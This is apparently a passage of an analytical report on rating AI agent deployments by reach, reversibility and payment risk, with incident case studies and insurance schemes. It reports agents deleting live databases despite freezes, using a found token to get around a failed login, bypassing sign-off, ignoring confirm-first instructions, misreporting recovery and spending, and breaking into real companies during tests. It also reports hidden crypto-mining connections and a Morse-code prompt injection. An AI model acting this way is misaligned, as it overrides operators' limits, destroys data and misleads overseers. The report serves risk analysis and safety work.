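How much people will rely on a system is also harder to know in advance than which tools it has. A company that sells dosing software knows who its users are, but a general chatbot's operator may learn only after release how many teenagers confide in it. The operator can then study sample conversations and update the rating, much as it would reassess an agent after giving it a new tool.

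If the lowest level of the classification means only that a system can't change anything directly, it can justify skipping approval for each output, but not skipping tests before release, as people often use it to do. A companion chatbot for teenagers and a search tool for a company's own manuals both belong at that level, but the chatbot needs far more testing.

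## Cases in which an agent could reach more than its operators thought

To assign the right consequence tier, an operator needs to know what the agent can reach. Incident collections rarely record an agent's permissions, but in a few well-documented cases the operators later explained what they had thought the agent could reach and what it was actually connected to.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosted the app. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent still deleted the app's live database, including records on 1,206 executives. According to SaaStr, the team had never imagined that testing and live use shared one database.

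The agent then claimed that recovery was impossible. As Fortune (2025) reports, Lemkin got the data back himself.

Replit has since separated the development and live databases and lets the agent edit only the development one. But according to Replit's documentation, publishing an app also applies structural changes, such as deleted tables, to the live database. An operator who assumes the agent can't affect live data would still be partly wrong.

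In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online-course community DataTalks.Club, had Claude Code move another project's website to Amazon's cloud. He used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" listing the ones it controls. Claude advised against adding the new site to the course platform's Terraform setup, but he did so to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates.

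While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked it, which put the whole course platform on Terraform's list of managed resources. The agent then proposed deleting everything on the list with one command. Grigorev thought the list contained only duplicates and let the command run.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes losing two and a half years of coursework along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The agent's access to the cloud account had put the platform at risk from the start, but the new file changed what one routine command would delete.

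The third deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login failed. The agent searched for another way in and found a token (a stored key to an online service) in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains at its hosting provider, Railway, but it gave access to the entire account. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database and its backups.

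Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that his company "had no idea" the token could do this. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway later recovered the data from its own backups, and Crane confirmed this on 27 April.

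Crane complains that customers couldn't limit what Railway's tokens can do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The tokens he describes are mainly limited in which projects they can reach, while Crane also wanted to limit what a token can do within a project.

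Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

The operators misjudged how recoverable their data was, as well as what the agents could reach. Lemkin could restore his data without help, so his loss would be roughly R1 under the Reversibility Classes, although the agent had told him it was permanent. Grigorev was relaxed at first because he trusted his nightly backups, but only the provider could repair his loss, which made it R3. Crane's loss was R3 for the same reason. Kaya and colleagues point out that a layer the agent couldn't reach saved the data in all three cases.

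### An outage at Amazon and a mailbox

In December 2025 a service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, as summarised by GeekWire, of a 13-hour interruption that began when Kiro decided to delete and rebuild an environment.

Amazon doesn't dispute the outage, but attributes it to "user error" and a misconfigured role. It says the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", so even by Amazon's account, the actual action space was larger than the declared one.

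The spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. However, Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed a required two-person sign-off. Amazon says the safeguards it added afterwards include mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that any earlier requirement had a gap.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her mailbox and told it to confirm before acting. It deleted hundreds of e-mails without asking, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the agent lost the instruction when it condensed its conversation history. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer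 that hosted it.

Yue had reason to know that the agent could delete mail, since she had told it to ask first. She underestimated how much it would do without her, so the gap in this case was between declared and actual autonomy.

### Security tests that reached real companies

In the other cases, the companies harmed had nothing to do with the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. In each test, the model was instructed to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

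| Model | What followed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's systems |
| An internal research model | It entered one company's systems, but stopped once it concluded that they were real |
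| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It entered outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, knew about the open connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incident with Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach about the other incidents hadn't noticed anything.

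Meta and Google had similar incidents. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model breached a company and changed its internal systems. Gold writes in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the contractor that ran the test. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026). Because Meta and Google used the same contractor, these incidents are not independent evidence of how often test environments let agents reach outside systems.

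A deployment's reach can exceed its permissions through exploitable vulnerabilities as well as bad configuration. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts these incidents with one at OpenAI, where an agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Even an accurate list of permissions would not have included that route, because the actions available to a sufficiently capable model depend partly on which vulnerabilities it can exploit.

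Knowing accurately what an agent can do doesn't prevent harm either. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

### How each scheme would have classified the deployments

None of these operators published a tier in advance, so the first column of rungs below is reconstructed from their accounts. Anthropic came closest to stating one when it admitted that a test environment with only fictional contents "may appear to be low-risk". Rung 4 here means that the operator couldn't undo the action alone. The AI Act column assumes that the Act's rules already applied.

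| Case | Rung expected beforehand | Rung shown by the outcome | AI Act | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 2: test data | 2: the rollback worked, but the data was live | Transparency | Meant to be L4, acted at L5 |
| DataTalks.Club | 2: duplicates that Terraform could recreate | 4: only Amazon could restore the data | Transparency | L5: Grigorev had switched approvals off |
| PocketOS | 2: a test environment | 4: only Railway could restore the data | Transparency | Meant to be L4, acted at L5 |
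| Kiro | 2: a repair with limited access | 3: customers lost a service | Transparency | L4 by default, reportedly L5 in use |
| OpenClaw | 4 if it could delete mail permanently, otherwise 2 | Unchanged | Transparency | Meant to be L4, acted at L5 |
| Security tests | 2: a sealed environment | 4: nobody can recall copied data | Mostly outside the Act, which exempts most testing before release | L5: no human took part during the runs |

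The AI Act's categories wouldn't have warned anyone, since they are the same for all five agents in ordinary use.

An autonomy level of L5 would have been a fair warning for both the security tests, where runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and DataTalks.Club. Lowering the level might not have helped at DataTalks.Club, because Grigorev saw the destructive command before it ran and thought it made sense, so he would probably have approved it.

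An L4 classification would have been falsely reassuring at Replit, at PocketOS and in Yue's mailbox. In each case, the requirement to ask existed only as an instruction to the model, and nothing stopped the agent when it didn't follow that instruction. An operator should classify such a deployment as L5, regardless of its instructions.

The ladder would also have reassured the operators, because they would have put nearly all of these deployments on rung 2. A rung based on the agents' real access would have given good warning at DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and Amazon, and in the security tests. It would have helped Lemkin less, because the ladder doesn't distinguish test data from live data if both can be restored.

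In most of these cases, the operators could easily have found out what the agent could reach. Anthropic notes that checking every route to the internet before the tests could have exposed the problem. PocketOS could have asked Railway what the token allowed, and SaaStr could have asked Replit which database the agent was using. Grigorev would have had more trouble timing a check, because the state file changed while the agent was working.

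Putting every unrecognised tool in the worst class would have been of limited help, because people can only classify a tool they know about. The domain token wasn't on anyone's list of things the agent could use.

### How often this happens

These cases show that agents find and use forgotten credentials, and that supposedly separate environments can be connected. How common either problem is remains unknown, because an operator whose agent never uses its excess access has no incident to report and may never discover the access.

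Publicity also affects which cases become known. Yue's post about her inbox drew nearly 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and her job surely contributed to the interest.

Many of the details come from people and companies with a stake in the story. Crane wrote his account before the data came back and had already contacted lawyers, while Railway and Amazon were defending their own products. The agents' explanations are even weaker evidence. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and Anthropic now regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

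The security tests are unusual because they allow an estimate of how often break-ins happened. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. But the review missed some runs that had internet access. The models were also told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary work.

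The rate would also depend on the model. When Anthropic simulated a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

### Was this only bad access management?

Defenders of consequence tiers can reply that the tiers were fine and the permissions were wrong. Amazon argues the same misconfiguration could have caused trouble with any developer tool or with manual work. Grigorev blames himself. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* he argues that an agent should have no access to a live database, because a capable model can get around a ban on particular commands. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

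The reply is mostly right about the remedy. Without needing a new classification, Replit separated its databases, Railway delayed its deletions, and Grigorev made backups that Terraform can't delete.

But the reply also weakens the case for using tiers to predict harm. Operators assign a tier based on what they believe the agent can reach, so when they are wrong about access, they also get the tier wrong. In these cases, the mistake nearly always made the deployment look safer than it was. A low tier is therefore only as reliable as the check of what the agent can reach, though a high tier is still informative because it reflects a danger that somebody has noticed.

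Amazon's comparison with other tools also understates what an agent adds, because an agent's working action space can include access that employees would leave unused. People at PocketOS had no reason to use a domain token on a storage volume, so the token's extra permissions didn't matter much until an agent looked for a way around an obstacle. In the database experiments, restricted agents also sometimes used an administrator's password they had come across.

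A misconfiguration does not settle who is responsible. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents more an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and would do harm to complete a task. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asks for federal containment requirements.

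Operators who keep using tiers could record, for each tier, how and when somebody last tested the agent's access. At DataTalks.Club, even a test from the same evening could have been out of date by the time the agent ran its last command.

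## Payments and trades: cases, loss models and insurance

An operator can limit what an agent spends even without being able to list everything it might delete, because the size of a payment is visible before the money leaves. This is the best argument for giving payments their own tier. But a single financial tier rates a card purchase and a cryptocurrency transfer as equally serious, even though a bank may be able to reverse the purchase and nobody can reverse the transfer. This difference now affects many more agents, because the number of public servers that can execute payments grew more than thirtyfold between January 2025 and February 2026.

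### How far a payment can be reversed

The table gives typical US rules and the probable Reversibility Class of each payment.

| Method | Who can get the money back | For how long | Probable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The merchant, or the card issuer if the cardholder's dispute succeeds | 60 days from the statement by law, often about 120 under card networks' rules | R2 if the merchant gives refunds, otherwise R3 |
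| Batch bank transfer (ACH) | The sender's bank can request a reversal if the amount or recipient was wrong | Five banking days | R3 |
| Wire transfer | The recipient's bank, normally only if the recipient agrees | No fixed period once that bank has accepted the payment | R3 |
| Instant payment | The same as for a wire | The same, but the bank accepts the payment within seconds | R3 |
| Cryptocurrency | Only the recipient, though an exchange or a token's issuer can sometimes freeze the coins | No period | R4 if the recipient is a stranger |

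These options may not recover the money. A batch reversal fails if the recipient has already emptied the account, and a company that checks its accounts once a month will usually notice the mistake after the five days are over.

The rules also deal mainly with fraud and processing errors, and an agent's bad purchase may be neither. US law on debit payments, for example, doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the payer the card or password. A bank could argue that this covers an agent whose user logged it in. In the UK, banks must usually refund consumers up to £85,000 if fraudsters trick them into sending an instant payment, but this rule doesn't cover honest mistakes. Many of the protections apply only to consumers, so a company's accounts department may have fewer ways to recover a payment than an individual does.

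An agent that buys the wrong shares can sell them a minute later, but at whatever the price is by then. R3 fits trades better than R2 because the remedy is known but how much it will cost is not.

### A dozen eggs and 55.5 ETH

In February 2025 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought eggs without being asked to, and Fowler learned of the purchase from his credit card app, as he describes in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported spending $19.68.

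OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and should have asked for confirmation. According to *Introducing Operator*, OpenAI also trained the agent to hand over to the user when a task requires payment details. That safeguard probably wasn't triggered, because Fowler had a card saved with the delivery service and checkout didn't require entering one. He writes that he hadn't thought about the saved cards when he logged the agent in.

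According to AARP, the US association for older people, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's later agent mode to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI therefore already splits payments into at least two tiers.

The second case involved AIXBT, an agent known for its commentary on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025 an attacker reportedly broke into its control dashboard and queued two prompts, after which the agent transferred 55.5 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $106,200 (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*). The money came from a "simulation wallet" that was for building model portfolios but held real coins.

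The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) suggests that the attacker may have manipulated the agent through social media posts, but AIXBT's maintainer insists in the article that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". If the maintainer is right, the loss was closer to an ordinary break-in than to an agent's error. Either way, the agent could spend the money without anyone's approval.

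The AIXBT loss was about 3,400 times the cost of the eggs, and no card issuer could have reversed it. A scheme that classifies actions only by whether they are financial would put both at the same level.

### Twelve classes of action in finance

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a finer division. Their working draft comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, and Hsu formerly headed the US regulator of national banks. They order an agent's actions mainly by reversibility:

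| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Calculate a score | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Full |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest escalating a case | Full |
| A5 Write internally | Update a customer record | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partial |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
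| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, or trade within a cancellation window | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds further risk |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Adds further risk |

An agent's profile would list the classes it may and may not use, along with its autonomy, field of work and safeguards. Separating A8 from A9 improves on a single financial tier, but A9 includes all "payment execution", so Operator's egg purchase would be in the same class as a wire transfer.

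### Is reading safer than drafting a wire?

Hsu and colleagues argue that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Ranking the two by autonomy level would reverse that order.

Hsu and colleagues' table rates drafting as A3, which is fully reversible, so the assistant is much riskier than the reader only if a person's approval click counts as part of what the assistant does. Counting it is reasonable if people click without looking. Hsu and colleagues would check this in the approval logs by measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest slipping in wrong proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers approve by reflex, the deployment moves from tier T2 to the more autonomous T3, whatever its settings.

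The assistant's added risk depends on the reviewer. At the error rate and cost in the earlier invoice example, the expected loss on 1,000 wires a month would be $4,200 with a careful reviewer and $21,000 with one who approves everything. The reading agent can't lose money directly, so the claim is right about direct losses.

However, the action classes leave out data leaks and theft. If the reading agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of causing a $5 million leak, its expected monthly loss is $5,000, more than that of the wire assistant with a careful reviewer. Hsu and colleagues accept that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier, and they record that access separately. The claim holds for actions, but an operator shouldn't use it to rank whole deployments.

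### Putting a price on each action

*Insuring Every Action* sorts actions into seven classes. Before an action goes ahead, software assigns its class by working through the questions below in order and stopping at the first yes.

| Question | Class | What happens if the price doesn't fit the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind an outside party? | External commitment | A person decides |
| Does it move more money than a set cap? | High monetary | The agent drafts it for approval |
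| Does it move a smaller sum? | Low monetary | No price, so it goes ahead |
| Does it change or remove something for good? | Destructive | The software only logs the proposal |
| Does it change something that can be restored? | Modifying write | The software shows the change without making it |
| Does it only add something? | Additive write | No price, so it goes ahead |
| None of these | Read-only | No price, but a separate limit on reading |

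The price is a reserve, an amount set aside in case the action goes wrong. It equals the estimated extra loss compared with the safe alternative in the last column, plus a margin for error. The software deducts the reserve from a fixed budget and doesn't return it, even if nothing goes wrong.

For refunds, one of the paper's tests uses this formula, with a minimum of zero:

reserve = 1.5 × (amount − 50)

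A $500 refund needs a reserve of 1.5 × 450 = 675 units. If the budget is 500 units, the agent can't pay the refund by itself.

An agent could get around an early version of the rule by issuing ten $50 coupons, each of which required no units. The stronger version adds up everything one merchant gives one customer within a period, so the ten coupons also require 675 units. It checks the total before releasing the first coupon. This handles many small refunds that no approval threshold would catch. The 1.5 and the $50 are terms of the contract rather than estimates from past refunds.

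### What the priced actions showed

The paper applies the scheme to four environments to find how large a budget must be before the software allows half of the agent's proposed actions, weighted by importance.

| Environment | Material | Budget for half |
|---|---|---|
| Refund desk | Five simulated scenarios | 289 |
| Online shop | 30 recorded benchmark runs | 576 |
| Airline | 30 recorded benchmark runs | 1,014 |
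| Database | 360 series of proposals from three models | 6,457 |

According to the paper, the order follows how irreversible the most serious actions are in each environment. Deleting a database table requires a reserve of about 6,400 units, more than nine times the reserve for the $500 refund. But the loss model already assumes that deleting a table causes a large loss, so this result can't confirm that destroying data deserves a higher tier than most payments. The database figure is also doubtful, because the paper's text puts it above 8,000, outside the range of budgets tested.

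The refund desk shows the trade-off more clearly. Without any limit, the average loss was $302. A budget of 200 units cut it to $42 but allowed only 40% of the weighted actions, and with a budget of 1,000 units the loss was back to $302. Wrongly refusing a customer also counted as a loss, so blocking every action would still have produced losses.

In a live test with three models and two database tasks, a budget of 500 units prevented all losses in 30 runs because it was too small to permit the harmful action. A budget of 6,500 units permitted it, and how often it happened then depended on the model. In all five of their runs, two GPT models deleted a table that was still in use, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five.

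All of these are modelled losses. No customer lost money, and no insurer set the prices.

### Insurance that pays when an agent breaks a promise

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme closer to a guarantee. An agent's provider makes a promise, such as that the agent will never pay more than a certain sum, and locks up a deposit on a blockchain. The software logs each tool call. A user who notices a broken promise files a claim, and an independent verifier checks the log. If the log confirms the breach, the deposit pays out a fixed amount.

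They consider what such promises could have covered in nine real incidents:

| Incident | What a promise could have covered | What would have remained outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted a live database | Using a destructive tool without recorded permission | Calls that the provider hadn't declared destructive |
| OpenClaw deleted a Meta director's e-mails | Each unapproved deletion through a mail tool | The e-mails affected, if a general command deleted them |
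| An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wiped a user's home folder | Running the command without approval | Which files an approved command would delete |
| Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden connection and mined cryptocurrency | A logged connection to an unlisted computer | A connection made inside a general command, and unlogged mining |
| OpenAI agents exchanged messages through a software repository | Writing to a repository meant only for reading | A list of allowed sites wouldn't have helped, because the repository was on it |
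| Bankrbot sent an attacker about $150,000 | A payment above a cap or to an unlisted recipient | Payments without a logged amount and recipient |
| Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about $450,000 | The same | The same |
| An OpenAI agent uploaded a workbook to a public site | A logged upload to an unlisted site | Uploads by code the agent wrote |
| An agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Nothing | Whether a text is defamatory |

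The payments by Bankrbot and Lobstar Wilde are the best fit for insurance, because a payment cap and a list of allowed recipients are easy to check and the agent's reasons don't matter. Bankrbot, which controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in Morse code and got the chatbot Grok to pass on. Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent a stranger more than the roughly $320 they had asked for. Operator's purchase of eggs was also a payment, but it would be harder to insure because an agent that pays by clicking in a browser may leave a log that shows the clicks but not the amount.

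Even when an incident is covered, the payout may be less than the loss because the provider fixes it in advance. Hua and colleagues have no model for setting the amount, so a victim could lose $450,000 and receive $500. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 also limit compensation, capping their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If an operator's agent gives away the operator's own coins, a payout from the operator's deposit compensates nobody.

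The system detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 benchmark runs that contained one. In simulated customer service, it did so in only 16% to 19%, because customers gave consent in conversation. Recording that consent as structured data raised the rate to between 58% and 63%. The system raised a false alarm in about 7% of the runs without a violation.

### The Binance theft and the missing claims data

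In October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*). In Binance's account, the attack involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the exchange's own AI tools (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

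Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI makes hacking much easier (24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026)). In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert instead emphasizes Binance's own AI tools, which became part of the attack. Neither view establishes what the thieves could have taken without the tool.

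The attackers used the tool to reach the wallet systems, and the withdrawals then continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). The tool may therefore have been unable to make payments itself, and if so, a tier based on its direct actions would have given little warning. According to the same report, $2.85 billion, or 45%, was blocked afterwards, so even stolen cryptocurrency can sometimes be blocked. Binance also says it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October (EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026)), but that doesn't mean it recovered the stolen coins.

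The theft was about 9,000 times as large as the Operator, AIXBT, Bankrbot and Lobstar Wilde losses combined. Any estimate of the average loss from agents with access to money will therefore depend almost entirely on whether it includes this case, in which the AI's role is unclear.

Insurers' claims would be better evidence than a few famous cases, because an insurer knows how many customers it covers as well as what it has paid them. It is unclear whether any insurer has published claims sorted by what the agent did. Neither *Insuring Every Action* nor Hua and colleagues base their figures on such data. Claims would also usually omit small losses, such as the price of a dozen eggs, because policies usually exclude losses below a deductible.
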